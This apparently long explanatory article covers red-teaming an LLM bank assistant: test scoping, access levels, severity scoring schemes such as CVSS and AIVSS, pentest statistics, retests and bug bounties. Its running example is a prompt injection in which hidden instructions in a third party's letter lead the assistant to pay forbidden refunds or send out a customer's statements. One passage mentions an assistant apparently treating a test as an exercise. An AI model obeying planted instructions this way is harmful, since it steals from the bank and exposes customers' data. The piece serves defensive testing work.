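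OWASP's *AI security testing* divides a pentest of an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure (such as credentials and logs), and messages between agents. The bank has only one agent, so the last layer hardly matters there. For the tool layer, OWASP recommends bypassing the model and sending crafted requests directly to the software that authorises them. This test shows whether the refund code enforces its own limit, because a limit that exists only in the system prompt gives no protection once an injection succeeds. The document search needs a similar test, in which the testers query it with different customers' credentials. The search fails if it returns another customer's statement, even if the model then declines to use the statement.

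Suppose the bank's finance department is nervous about the test, so the bank gives the testers only the model and its system prompt, with the refund tool disconnected. The testers can still provoke rude answers, extract the system prompt, or get the assistant to say it has paid a refund. But they can't learn whether a real refund request would have passed the checks in the bank's code. They could therefore miss a way to steal money, or report as serious a failure that the code already prevents.

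The table shows a draft scope that a cautious bank might propose.

| Limit in the draft | Why the bank might want it | What the testers can no longer find |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool disconnected | No money can move | Whether a persuaded model causes a payment |
| One customer account | Quick to set up | One customer reading another's statements |
| Testers may use the chat but not submit letters | Another department runs the document store | Indirect prompt injection |
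| No access to the clerk's screen | Staff have not agreed to take part | Whether a bad recommendation survives review |
| The app's web code excluded | Last year's pentest covered it | Newer flaws in that code, and attacks that combine them with the model |
| At most 500 messages a day | The supplier charges by use | Rare failures, and attacks that run up the bill |
| English only | The testers speak it | Failures in other languages |
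| Two weeks | Budget | Attacks that need months of ordinary-looking account history |

Most of these limits are reasonable individually, but together they narrow the engagement to testing whether a single English-speaking customer can get the model to produce prohibited output through conversation.

The second, third and fourth rows concern user roles, which are easy to forget because a chat window seems to have only one kind of user. Under the Japanese guide, the parties list possible attackers by position: an outsider on the internet, an employee or contractor in the office, and a privileged administrator in the data centre. If a position is difficult to arrange, the guide permits a desk exercise or simulation instead of an attack. A desk exercise might establish that a dishonest clerk could approve their own refunds, but it wouldn't show whether anyone at the bank would notice.

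OWASP also advises testers to leave out attacks whose risk the company would accept, but to save them in case its view changes. This saves time, but if testers leave out the small automatic refunds because the bank has accepted that risk, they will not discover that a stranger's letter can trigger one.

### What the testers can see

In a black-box test, the testers know no more about the system than an outsider does. In a white-box test, they can study its internals, and in a grey-box test, they have only partial information about them. The Japan AI Safety Institute counts grey-box tests as a special case of white-box tests, so two "white-box" engagements can differ substantially in what the testers saw.

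The bank rents its model, which limits how the model can be tested. According to the guide, a commercial model basically allows only black-box testing. The supplier might not give access to the internal parameters and might share only limited logs. The training data is probably unknown, so it is hard to check whether the model leaks personal information from it. A white-box test of the bank's assistant therefore means the testers can read what the bank has built around the model, such as the system prompt and the refund code.

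A black-box test comes closest to a real attacker's position, but a real attacker may have months. If the testers have ten days and spend four working out which documents the assistant reads, the bank has paid them to find out something it could have told them. They also have less time for attacks, so a clean result is weaker evidence than one from testers who started with the code. A tester with full access may use the exact wording of a refund rule to find an attack that few outsiders would find, and the bank then has to judge how an outsider could learn the rule. The guide allows a separate decision about access for each attack scenario, for example a black-box attack on the live service and a white-box attack in the development environment.

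### A copy or the live service

Testers on the live service face the real filters and fraud team. They can also slow the service for customers, and if the system learns from its conversations, their attacks may make it worse. The guide says the parties should discuss beforehand how fully they could restore it. If live testing is too difficult, the guide suggests using a staging environment (a copy that resembles the live system) or the developers' own environment, but warns that the results may differ.

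To keep the difference between test and production small, OWASP recommends that testers use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. They should send attacks through the application's interface instead of directly to the model, so that the filters apply. Hidden text should also reach the model by its normal route. At the bank, the testers would submit a letter the way a shop would, and check that the assistant retrieves it before testing whether the assistant follows the hidden instructions. OWASP also recommends planting some attacks in documents that the search ranks low, because software that combines or reorders search results can bring up unexpected passages.

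A copy can also solve the finance department's problem. The bank can leave the refund tool connected, let its code run all its checks, and then enter the payment in a test ledger. Help Net Security lists this practice, safe sandboxing of destructive tool calls, among the things serious vendors should support.

The bank's staff are harder to copy. Attacks set off alarms, and the Japanese guide suggests asking the security department to suppress alerts or exclude the testers from monitoring where necessary. But the guide also defines red teaming as a check on an organisation's response as well as its countermeasures. With the alerts off, the testers can't find out whether the fraud team would notice forty small refunds to one account. The bank could leave the alerts on for the last two days of the test and tell only one manager, who can call off the response before anyone freezes a real customer's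 account.

### Rules for the testers

Other companies impose some of the restrictions on testers. According to the guide, if the supplier's licence limits the number of queries, testers must avoid flooding the service and attacks that modify its infrastructure. The bank therefore won't learn from this engagement whether a flood of requests would take its assistant offline. It can ask the supplier for permission to test this, or leave it untested.

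The parties also decide how far testers should go to prove a flaw. The guide offers three levels: indicating that an attack may be possible, providing evidence that it would probably succeed, and confirming that it does. At the bank, a tester at the first level would point out that the refund code never checks whether the customer paid the fee. At the second, the tester would show the model requesting such a refund in the test copy. At the third, the tester would get the money paid into an account. The first level is the safest, but it leaves developers the most room to dispute the finding.

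The guide tells the parties to agree on criteria for stopping and continuing the test, how to repair unexpected damage, and whom to inform immediately about a critical flaw. They also need a plan for a real attack during the test, because a fraud team that assumes every strange request comes from the testers could miss a real theft.

For outside firms, the guide recommends contract terms on confidential information and security measures, a ban on subcontracting, and audits where necessary. It also describes a clause on liability for problems during the test as useful. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that teams whose work includes harmful content limit their members' exposure and offer them recovery services. In the interviews for *Organization Matters*, testers described a lack of such support, and one said that they had to look after their own mental health.

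The Japanese guide ties the schedule to the quality and number of attack scenarios, but its scheduling advice gives no number of days. It tells the parties to define success in advance and to decide how often to repeat each attack. If testers spend two of the ten working days in a two-week engagement getting accounts working and reading the documents, and two more writing the report, six remain for testing. Two testers who each make 25 careful attempts a day would make 300 attempts in that time, enough for 30 attacks tried ten times each. Even if every attempt failed, this would support an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate at best.

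### Published methods

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 20, 2026) divides an engagement into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP's earlier *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divided the subject into four areas: the model, the implementation, the infrastructure and runtime behaviour.

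NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the July draft phase by phase. During planning, teams define objectives, assemble people with the right skills and set the rules of engagement. During reconnaissance, they gather information about the target, for instance by inferring which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. During mapping, they chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, and compare the chart with published lists of threats to produce a test plan. In the persistence phase, they examine whether a compromise can outlast a single chat session, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, which they can test only if the bank doesn't reset its test copy every night.

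The parties set the rules in the first phase, but the testers discover what the system contains only in the third. On the fourth day, the bank's testers might learn that the assistant also reads the notes that clerks write in customers' files, which nobody had mentioned. Under a rigid contract, those notes are out of scope. The Japanese guide, by contrast, lets the team change the scope for individual attack scenarios and revise the schedule as it develops them. Commercial contracts could do the same by reserving a few days for whatever the mapping turns up.

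The guide's procedure has fifteen steps, with five each for preparation, attacks, and reporting and improvement. Management approves a proposal, and the lead tester must be independent of the manager responsible for the product. The team then writes risk scenarios that must address seven concerns: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. However, it selects which scenarios to test by their likelihood of success and their impact, after brainstorming with the product's managers, experts in the field, and security and risk staff. An undeserved refund has an obvious cost, so it will probably be selected. Worse treatment of customers who write in dialect is ranked against it, and may be left out if nobody at the brainstorming session has seen it happen.

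Under both methods, the parties set the objectives and the rules of engagement. The OWASP testing guidance requires testers to define minimum coverage in advance and list the categories they did not test, because "coverage gaps are findings". This requirement would help anyone who later reads the report. By that standard, the report should include the right-hand column of the bank's table.

### Who decides inside the company

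*Organization Matters* suggests that scope often depends on who has power inside a company. Researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to generative AI red teaming, recruiting them through social networks and then referrals. More than half of the participants had under a year of experience, five were university researchers, and only two worked for independent testing firms. The study can show what goes wrong in some organisations, but not how common those problems are.

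Eleven participants said that testing started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixing a basic design flaw at that stage is expensive, which gives managers a reason to keep such flaws out of the test. A tester from an outside firm described testing weather-prediction software. The team first generated false disaster warnings, which the managers liked enough to consider using for promotion. The team then got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The defenders couldn't fix this, and the managers angrily ordered the team to halt the attacks. Another outside tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, the boss was already hinting that the defending team had to win. If a test report doesn't mention an order to halt, readers can't tell whether an attack failed or the client stopped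 it.

Compliance also limited the scope of testing. On one social media platform, a four-person team tested a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each member had a set of keywords to monitor, and the team's discussions stayed within those sets. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. If the bank's compliance department supplied a similar list, an assistant that paid every undeserved refund would pass as long as it repeated none of the terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it did not want to be the least.

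Two of the accounts concern how testers choose their attacks. One manager told a team to ignore methods that were already public, assuming the engineers would have fixed them. That may be true, but a test is supposed to check such assumptions. A university researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. This is a fair point against white-box testing by insiders, though an outside firm that reads the code for two weeks should be less prone to this than someone who works with the developers every day.

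### Duties on both sides

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes borrowing the rules of computer-security red teaming to prevent some of this. It draws on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on traditional ones. In those papers, all of the AI teams and none of the traditional teams had exploited an AI component, but no AI team reported a stage of preparation with the client, a scan or a vulnerability analysis. These figures come from research literature, where a paper about a new jailbreak usually has no client, and commercial firms may prepare far more carefully.

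The paper's list of duties is more useful to the bank. The client should write the scope, the desired outcomes and the attackers of concern into the rules of engagement, and specify what it wants to receive, such as a report or a demonstration. It should give good-faith testers reasonable legal protection and let them publish flaws after a grace period. It should also decide who will notify other affected parties, and keep the testers informed about progress. The testers should help draft the rules from their own experience, put the client's goals first, stay within the agreed bounds and disclose flaws responsibly.

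The duty to help draft the rules matters most for scope, because it requires the firm to tell the bank that disconnecting the refund tool would spoil the test. That may be uncomfortable to say to a client before the contract is signed. None of the listed duties prevents a client from halting an agreed attack halfway. The bank could add a rule for that case requiring the firm to record every instruction to stop and the reason for it.

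The paper also discusses the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that borrowed rules would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. It replies that attackers take the easiest path through the whole system, and that components which are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. That reply is convincing for the refund tool, because a thief could use a flaw in either the model or the web code. It is less convincing for harms to customers because, as the paper acknowledges, traditional red teams mainly consider harm to organisations. The paper advises bringing in psychologists or sociologists where the goals include harm to people. A bank that reuses its old pentest contract will have a place to list assets but no place to list harms to customers, such as bad advice given to someone who is anxious.

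### Tests that reach outsiders

Rules of engagement bind the client and the testers, but a realistic test can affect people who never agreed to it. Under the Japanese guide, the team should notify the organisations whose systems an attack scenario would affect. This works when the testers know beforehand which systems they will affect, but that is harder to guarantee when an AI agent chooses its own steps.

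A human tester will usually comply with an instruction such as "do not contact third parties", but an agent, whether it is the target or the testers' own attack tool, may fail to follow it. The bank should therefore enforce its most important prohibitions with network controls, for example by letting the test copy connect only to addresses on an approved list.

Containing a test limits what the testers can learn. Suppose a hidden instruction in a letter makes the assistant send a customer's statement to an attacker's website. If the test network blocks the connection, the testers see the attempt but don't learn whether the bank's live defences would have stopped it. They could set up their own website inside the test network to receive the statement, and build imitation shops and mail servers for the assistant to deal with. This keeps outsiders safe, but the more artificial the surroundings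 look, the more likely the assistant is to treat the situation as an exercise, as the email assistant in Irarrázaval's challenge apparently did around its 500th message.

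## How findings are rated, reported and repaired

Most people will know the test only through the report the firm writes afterward. It usually opens with a page or two for managers that counts the findings at each level of severity. The scope section lists what the testers attacked and what the contract excluded, and the method section gives dates, accounts and tools. The findings take up most of the pages. For each one, the testers describe the weakness, provide evidence, rate the severity and recommend a repair. Disclaimers follow, typically that time was limited and that the results describe the system only as it stood on the test dates. If the client pays for a retest, the firm adds a status to each finding, such as "fixed", "partly fixed" or "risk accepted".

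Anyone who reads only the summary misses the exclusions and the disclaimers, which determine how much a short list of findings is worth.

Published findings tend to leave out numbers. *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), from Cobalt, a company that sells pentests, contains four anonymised examples from its clients. In one, pentesters bypassed an AI tutor's filters and made it discuss subjects unsuitable for its students. Each example covers the context, the exploitation, the impact and the recommended fix, but none gives the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the tutor failed half the time or once in a hundred attempts. The clients presumably received more detail.

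### One finding, written out

Suppose the bank's testers find that a letter can cause a refund. A good report might put the letter in a confidential appendix and record the finding as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Instructions in a third party's letter can make the assistant pay a refund that the bank's rules forbid |
| System | Test copy, build of 9 March; dated version of the supplier's model; system prompt 14; both filters on; refund tool connected to a test ledger |
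| Settings | Same randomness setting as in production; a new session for each attempt |
| Steps | Submit the letter by the route that shops use, log in as the customer, ask about the disputed payment |
| Result | 7 successes in 50 attempts, or 14% (95% confidence interval 6% to 27%) |
| Comparison | Same letter without the instructions: 0 in 50 |
| Choice of letter | Testers tried nine wordings ten times each, picked the best, then made 50 new attempts with it |
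| Judge | A payment in the test ledger that breaks the refund rules |
| Impact | $20 per success, paid into the customer's account |
| Outside the test | Whether the fraud team would notice; letters in other languages |
| Advice | Have the refund code check each request against the fees charged, and refuse automatic refunds while a letter is in the conversation |

The comparison rules out the possibility that the assistant simply pays anyone who asks about a disputed payment. The 50 new attempts matter because the best of nine wordings probably did well partly by luck. The 14% applies only to this letter and this configuration, and a thief may write a more effective letter.

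A single screenshot of the assistant announcing a refund contains almost none of this. The assistant may have announced a payment that never happened. The developers can't tell which model version was running, whether the filters were on, or whether the tester tried twice or 500 times. If they try the letter once, it has an 86% chance of failing, and they may dismiss the finding as a fluke. The screenshot and a matching ledger entry together would at least prove that the failure can happen.

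### The standard severity score

In a customer case study from the testing firm NetSPI, a Microsoft security engineer says that testers without set criteria can't determine what a test should include, how serious its findings are, or how thorough it was. Findings in ordinary software are usually rated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains that a rater using version 3 picks a value for each of eight parts, and a fixed formula converts these values into the score. Medium scores start at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

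| Part | What the rater decides | The bank's letter | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Anywhere on the network | Well |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker can expect repeatable success | Low or high | Badly, since 14% is neither |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs first | None | Well |
| User interaction | Whether someone else must act | Required: the customer asks a question | Fairly well, though the customer does nothing unusual |
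| Scope | Whether the damage crosses into a system under separate authority | Unclear: the model is persuaded, the refund code pays | Badly |
| Confidentiality | How much private data leaks | None | Well |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | Low: small refunds | Depends on how many letters arrive |
| Availability | How much service is lost | None | Well here, but a poor fit for attacks that run up the bill |

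If the rater chooses low attack complexity and treats the damage as confined to one system, the letter scores 4.3, which is Medium. Changing only the complexity to high gives 3.1, which is Low. Neither complexity rating describes the attack well. The attack is hardly difficult, since a thief who sends 50 such letters can expect about seven refunds, but no single letter is dependable. The formula doesn't include the success rate, so a letter that worked 90% of the time would also score 4.3 with low complexity.

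CVSS version 4.0 lets raters account for chance slightly better by adding a metric called "attack requirements". According to Tarlogic, this covers conditions for success that the attacker doesn't control, but its only possible values are "none" and "present". Version 4.0 also rates the effects on connected systems separately, which suits an assistant with tools. But it dropped the older "report confidence" metric, according to INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*. Raters could have used that metric to distinguish a finding backed by 50 recorded attempts from one backed by a screenshot.

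A severity score is also not a measure of risk, as NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns, though it is easily mistaken for one. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, adds that nobody should assess risk from the base score alone, and that including information about threats and the particular environment brings the score much closer to measuring risk. For the letter, that information includes the refund limit, the number of letters per month and the speed of the fraud team, all of which the bank knows better than its testers do.

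Researchers have also questioned whether CVSS scores distinguish between attacks on LLMs. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected 56 attacks of seven types and scored them under CVSS and three other schemes. The scores varied little between attacks. But three language models assigned them, with the two researchers checking the reasoning, and models are poor raters. Feng and colleagues asked eight models to score 240 bug bounty reports whose ratings the vendors and researchers had already agreed. With the best prompting, a model chose the right severity level for only 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium". When the models were wrong, they mostly rated severity too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low reports correctly.

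The uniform scores may therefore reflect the raters as much as CVSS. Another, simpler reason for them is that Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored techniques taken from research papers. A prompt injection technique that is only a nuisance in a joke generator could enable theft at the bank, so its severity can't be rated without knowing what the application can do.

Other work identifies more specific gaps in severity scoring. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk assessment framework applied to healthcare, found that CVSS 3.1 has no proper way to represent attacks that inflate costs or trap an agent in a loop of tool calls. Its raters had to approximate, which pushed different attacks towards similar scores. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) observes that an insider threat receives the same severity whether a company hosts the model itself or uses a third party's servers. In *SkillVetBench*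 (2026), which examines add-on "skills" for AI agents, prompt injection flaws averaged 3.57 under CVSS 4.0, a Low rating, even though such a flaw can give an attacker control of everything the agent can reach.

Human ratings vary too. For three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues studied most closely, two published ratings of the same flaw differed. Rating is difficult partly because one plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely contain. The bank's testers can help by separating what they observed, a $20 refund, from what they suspect, for example that a cleverer letter could obtain hundreds of dollars.

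### Scales designed for AI

OWASP is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, and released version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to how much freedom the agent has. The rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits:

- acting without human approval
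- powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of context
- randomness
- opacity
- lasting memory
- changing identities
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

If *B* is the CVSS score and *F* the sum of the ten ratings, the formula is

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

Here *T* is 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical, 0.97 if a working attack exists, and 1 if criminals already use one. *M* falls from 1 to 0.67 as the defences get stronger.

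Suppose the letter has a CVSS 4.0 score of 5.0. The assistant might get 1 for paying small refunds without approval and 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language. It might get 0.5 each for its limited tools, context, randomness, partial logs and memory within a session, and 0 for the other factors. Then *F* is 4.5 and the score is 7.2, which is High. If the rater counts the bank's filters as partial mitigation, *M* is 0.83 and the score falls to 6.0, which is Medium.

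The extra points for freedom make sense, because the same trick does more damage when the assistant can make payments. The points for randomness are odder. If the assistant always gave the same output for the same input, its randomness rating would be 0 and the score would be 6.9, or Medium. A letter that worked every time against a predictable assistant could therefore rank below one that worked 14% of the time against an unpredictable one. This is defensible because randomness makes failures harder to find and reproduce, but randomness is a property of the agent, not the attack. OWASP writes that agents require a shift from exploitability to probability, yet the formula doesn't include a measured success rate.

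OWASP also tells raters not to average scores or read much into decimals within a band. It calls the 0.67 floor provisional, and chose it because it believes no defence can remove all of the risk that an agent's freedom adds.

Microsoft rates severity by category instead of by formula, using a classification it announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click something. If the attack only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately. Extracting a system prompt is out of scope.

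These categories are much easier to apply than a formula, but they were made for Microsoft's products. The letter would probably be rated Important, because the attack works only when the customer asks a question. If a dishonest customer wrote the letter to get a refund on their own account, the attack would harm no other user, and neither description would fit. Theft of the bank's system prompt would be out of scope, even though the prompt contains the exact refund rules.

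In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that make a model help with cyberattacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The scale considers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The rating depends on the date. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but every scanner now detects that flaw, so the same output adds nothing today. The bank's letter would also get the lowest rating, because it gives nobody any hacking ability.

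Intigriti, a bug bounty company, sensibly holds that CVSS still suits many AI security findings, but that safety findings need a scale specific to the client. If a bank's assistant wrongly reassures an anxious customer, no data leaks and no service stops, so CVSS has almost nothing to measure. The bank would have to decide for itself how serious the error is, preferably before seeing the test results.

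### Cobalt's records

Cobalt provides the largest published set of figures on what happens to LLM findings. The Cyentia Institute, a data analysis firm, works with Cobalt on the records. The table below combines the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) and *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) with Cobalt's own publications.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of LLM findings that testers rated high risk | 32% | 32% |
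| The same share across all pentests | 13% | 12% |
| Share of high-risk LLM findings that clients fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Typical time to fix one | 19 days | 36 days |

For comparison, the 2025 records show that clients fixed 69% of serious findings across all kinds of pentest.

The 32% is the share of reported findings that were serious, not the share of LLM applications with a serious flaw. Neither year's figure measures the number of serious flaws per application. If testers report ten findings on one application, three of them serious, and fifty on another, five of them serious, the second has more serious flaws but a lower share (10% compared with 30%). The share also rises when testers leave minor problems out of the report.

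The testers also decide what counts as serious. Cyentia, as an independent analyst, can check the arithmetic, but it can't tell whether a pentester would rate the same weakness more severely in an LLM application than in a website, where testers have decades of precedent for judging severity. Some clients probably came to Cobalt because they already suspected trouble, and others because they take security seriously, so the records may overstate or understate the problem in LLM applications generally. Cobalt sells these tests and has an interest in alarming figures. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it does affect how Cobalt presents them. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) describes unfixed findings as "rotting in production", but a finding can stay open in the database after the application has been shut down or the client has blocked the attack some other way.

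Some of the percentages must be based on few findings. Cobalt lists seven common types of finding from its 2024 LLM tests, and the smallest total that fits all seven percentages is 165 findings. With that total, SQL injection, the most common type at 19.4%, would account for 32 findings, several of which could come from a single client. In 2026, Cobalt describes insecure plugins and model theft as "catastrophic when they land". It reports that 50% of the findings of each type were severe, but each type made up only 0.5% of all findings. The 2026 percentages fit a total of about 400 findings, which would mean two findings of each type, one of them severe.

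The 32% figures from 2025 and 2026 probably share many of the same findings, because the 2025 figures on LLM tests pool records from 2022 to 2025 and the 2026 report covers five years. They are therefore not independent measurements, but Cobalt takes the repeated figure as proof that it isn't an effect of the technology's novelty.

The share of LLM findings fixed and the typical repair time both rose. Cobalt's explanation is that clients fixed only the easy flaws at first and have now begun on the hard ones, which take longer. That may be right, but overlapping records could produce the same pattern even if clients had not changed their behaviour. Many LLM findings were recent when Cobalt compiled the first report, so the slow repairs were unfinished. Some were complete a year later, which would raise both figures. To tell these explanations apart, Cobalt would have to track each year's findings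 separately and compare them at the same age. Cobalt called the 19-day figure a mean in 2025 and a median in 2026. The later label is probably correct, because Cyentia generally reports medians.

### Why repair is hard

In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low repair rate largely to flaws inside the models, which clients often can't fix themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, two old web flaws that clients can fix in their own code, made up 29% of the findings in 2024. Cobalt's 2025 report also mentions a lack of expertise, small budgets and pressure to release quickly. Some companies review a finding and decide not to fix it.

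Prompt injection, though, really is hard to fix. The bank's developers might first add a filter that recognises the wording of the testers' letter. The filter blocks that letter, but a new one that makes the same request in different words gets through. Cobalt points out that developers can't neutralise a prompt the way they neutralise dangerous characters to prevent cross-site scripting, because the model has to interpret the text to do its job.

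The developers could next ask the supplier to train the model to resist such letters, but the supplier has other customers and its own timetable, and the improvement will be partial. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that no model generalises perfectly from its training, so some jailbreaks will always succeed, although stronger defences can make successful ones much rarer. Anthropic's draft scale lets raters raise a jailbreak's severity if nobody can fix it soon.

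The third option is to accept that a letter will sometimes change the model's decision, and to limit the consequences. The refund code can check that the bank charged the fee and that the bank's rules allow a refund. It can also send the request to a clerk whenever the conversation includes a letter from outside. OWASP recommends this approach when most of a finding's score comes from the agent's freedom. It advises reducing the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or adding human oversight, because patching the underlying flaw alone will not reduce the risk much. In a similar example from Cobalt, pentesters extracted personal data from a fraud detection system, and the fix included restricting the model to the data fields it needed.

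The case for limits rests mainly on how the software works, and less on measured comparisons of repairs. It is still a strong case, because a limit in code applies however a request is worded, including in ways a filter wasn't built to catch. But limits make the product less useful, and the clerk has to handle every refund that the assistant no longer pays. Limits also do little to prevent harmful content. The AI tutor could say something unsuitable without using any tool, so Cobalt could only recommend better filters, stricter input checks and a revised system prompt.

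### What a passed retest proves

After the repair, the testers try the letter again. If they try once and it fails, they learn almost nothing, because a letter that works 14% of the time would fail 86% of the time without any repair. With 20 attempts, an unrepaired assistant has only a 5% chance of resisting every one, assuming the original rate really was 14%. If it was 6%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the testers need about 50 attempts for the same assurance. They can't work out how many attempts they need if the original finding was only a screenshot of one success.

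Suppose all 50 attempts fail. If the success rate were still 14%, this would happen in only about one of every 1,900 retests, so the repair almost certainly made this letter less effective. But the letter may still work sometimes. If it works 3% of the time, there is a 22% chance that all 50 attempts fail, and a thief who sends 100 copies has a 95% chance of getting at least one refund.

The retest also covers only the wordings the testers use. If the developers have seen the letter, they may have built the repair around it, knowingly or not. The testers should therefore withhold several working letters from the developers and write new ones after studying the repair. They should also run ordinary letters and legitimate refund requests through the assistant, because a filter that rejects every letter would pass the retest and leave customers unable to dispute a payment.

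A limit in code is easier to check because the testers can bypass the model and send forbidden requests directly to the refund code. If the code uses fixed rules, the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, so the testers need to see only one refusal for each case. They can then spend their time on other cases, such as a fee that the bank has already refunded or two requests that arrive at the same moment.

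The word "fixed" in the status column could refer to any of these retests. A more useful entry would read, "Original letter failed in 50 of 50 attempts on the build of 2 April; five new letters led the model to request a refund in 4 of 50 attempts, and the refund code rejected all four requests."

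## Bug bounties and public competitions

The bank's pentesters leave after two weeks, but a bug bounty stays open. If a customer later discovers that a letter can trigger a refund, they can report it for a reward. A public competition lasts for days or weeks, and its organisers choose the targets and prizes. Both are open to many testers and pay by result. Most participants earn little or nothing, so a company can get far more attempts this way than it could afford by the hour. Competition organisers usually record failed attempts too, whereas a company that runs a bounty usually sees only the reports that people decide to send.

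### From submission to payment

Someone who finds a flaw submits a report with the steps and evidence, often through a platform such as HackerOne, which hosts bounties for many companies. A reviewer then triages the report by checking that the flaw falls within the published scope, that nobody has reported it before, and that the steps reproduce it. If the report is valid, the company rates the flaw's severity, repairs it and pays according to its price list. The report may become public if the company agrees.

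On HackerOne, the reviewer closes each report with a status that can change the reporter's reputation score. "Resolved" adds seven points, "Not Applicable" subtracts five and "Spam" subtracts ten. "Informative", which is for accurate reports that need no action, leaves the score unchanged. If the bank's reviewer thinks a $20 refund is too small to matter, the letter will be marked "Informative", and a bank that counts only resolved reports will have no record of a flaw.

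Reviewers can also judge similar reports differently. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which companies had accepted 8,542. (The overall acceptance rate is probably lower, since companies have little reason to publish reports they reject.) Among these reports, the researchers found 259 nearly identical pairs with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs and the worse one in 66, and the two had equal reputations in the other 38. Reviewers may be giving experienced reporters the benefit of the doubt. But in the paper's main example, the two reviewers may both have been right, because the same web flaw appeared in different places. One report was about a company's app, and the other was about the website of Kubernetes, an open-source project, where the reviewer noted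 that an attacker could not use the flaw to change anything sensitive.

Reviewers also receive many AI-written reports that look convincing but describe flaws that don't exist. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to sort the reports, it recognised only 28% of the invalid ones. In the one category where they gave it past rejections for comparison, it recognised 86% of them.

Duplicate reports help show how many flaws remain undiscovered, although they are a nuisance for reviewers and usually a disappointment for reporters. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, a flaw that the company already knows about earns nothing. If forty valid reports describe only five flaws, and several people found each one, the next report will probably describe one of the same five. If the forty reports describe forty different flaws, many more probably remain.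 The Good-Turing estimate relies on this reasoning, so a bank that deletes its duplicates can't use it. The estimate is only rough here because bounty hunters tend to look in the same places.

### What AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the largest study of these rules. Piao, Li and Woods took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, vendor websites and search engines for each vendor's policy. For 96 vendors (36%), they found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and most of the rest published only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

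The table shows how those policies treat some types of flaw.

| Flaw | Times policies mention it | Times they accept it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

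The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucination, but one acceptance in seven mentions is 14%. More importantly, these percentages leave out every vendor whose policy doesn't mention the flaw. The 71% for prompt injection represents ten acceptances, so at most 4% of the 264 vendors explicitly invite such reports. For jailbreaks, the figure is about 1%.

Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy and has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run any code. Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors in this "silent" group. They classify another 103 as restrictive, but only seven of those refuse AI reports outright, and the other 96 have no reporting channel.

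The table shows that vendors fairly consistently accept a flaw when it breaks a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer's data from another, and are less willing to accept one when the only result is bad text. These criteria fit a thief's letter better than bad advice to an anxious customer. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other software, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less.

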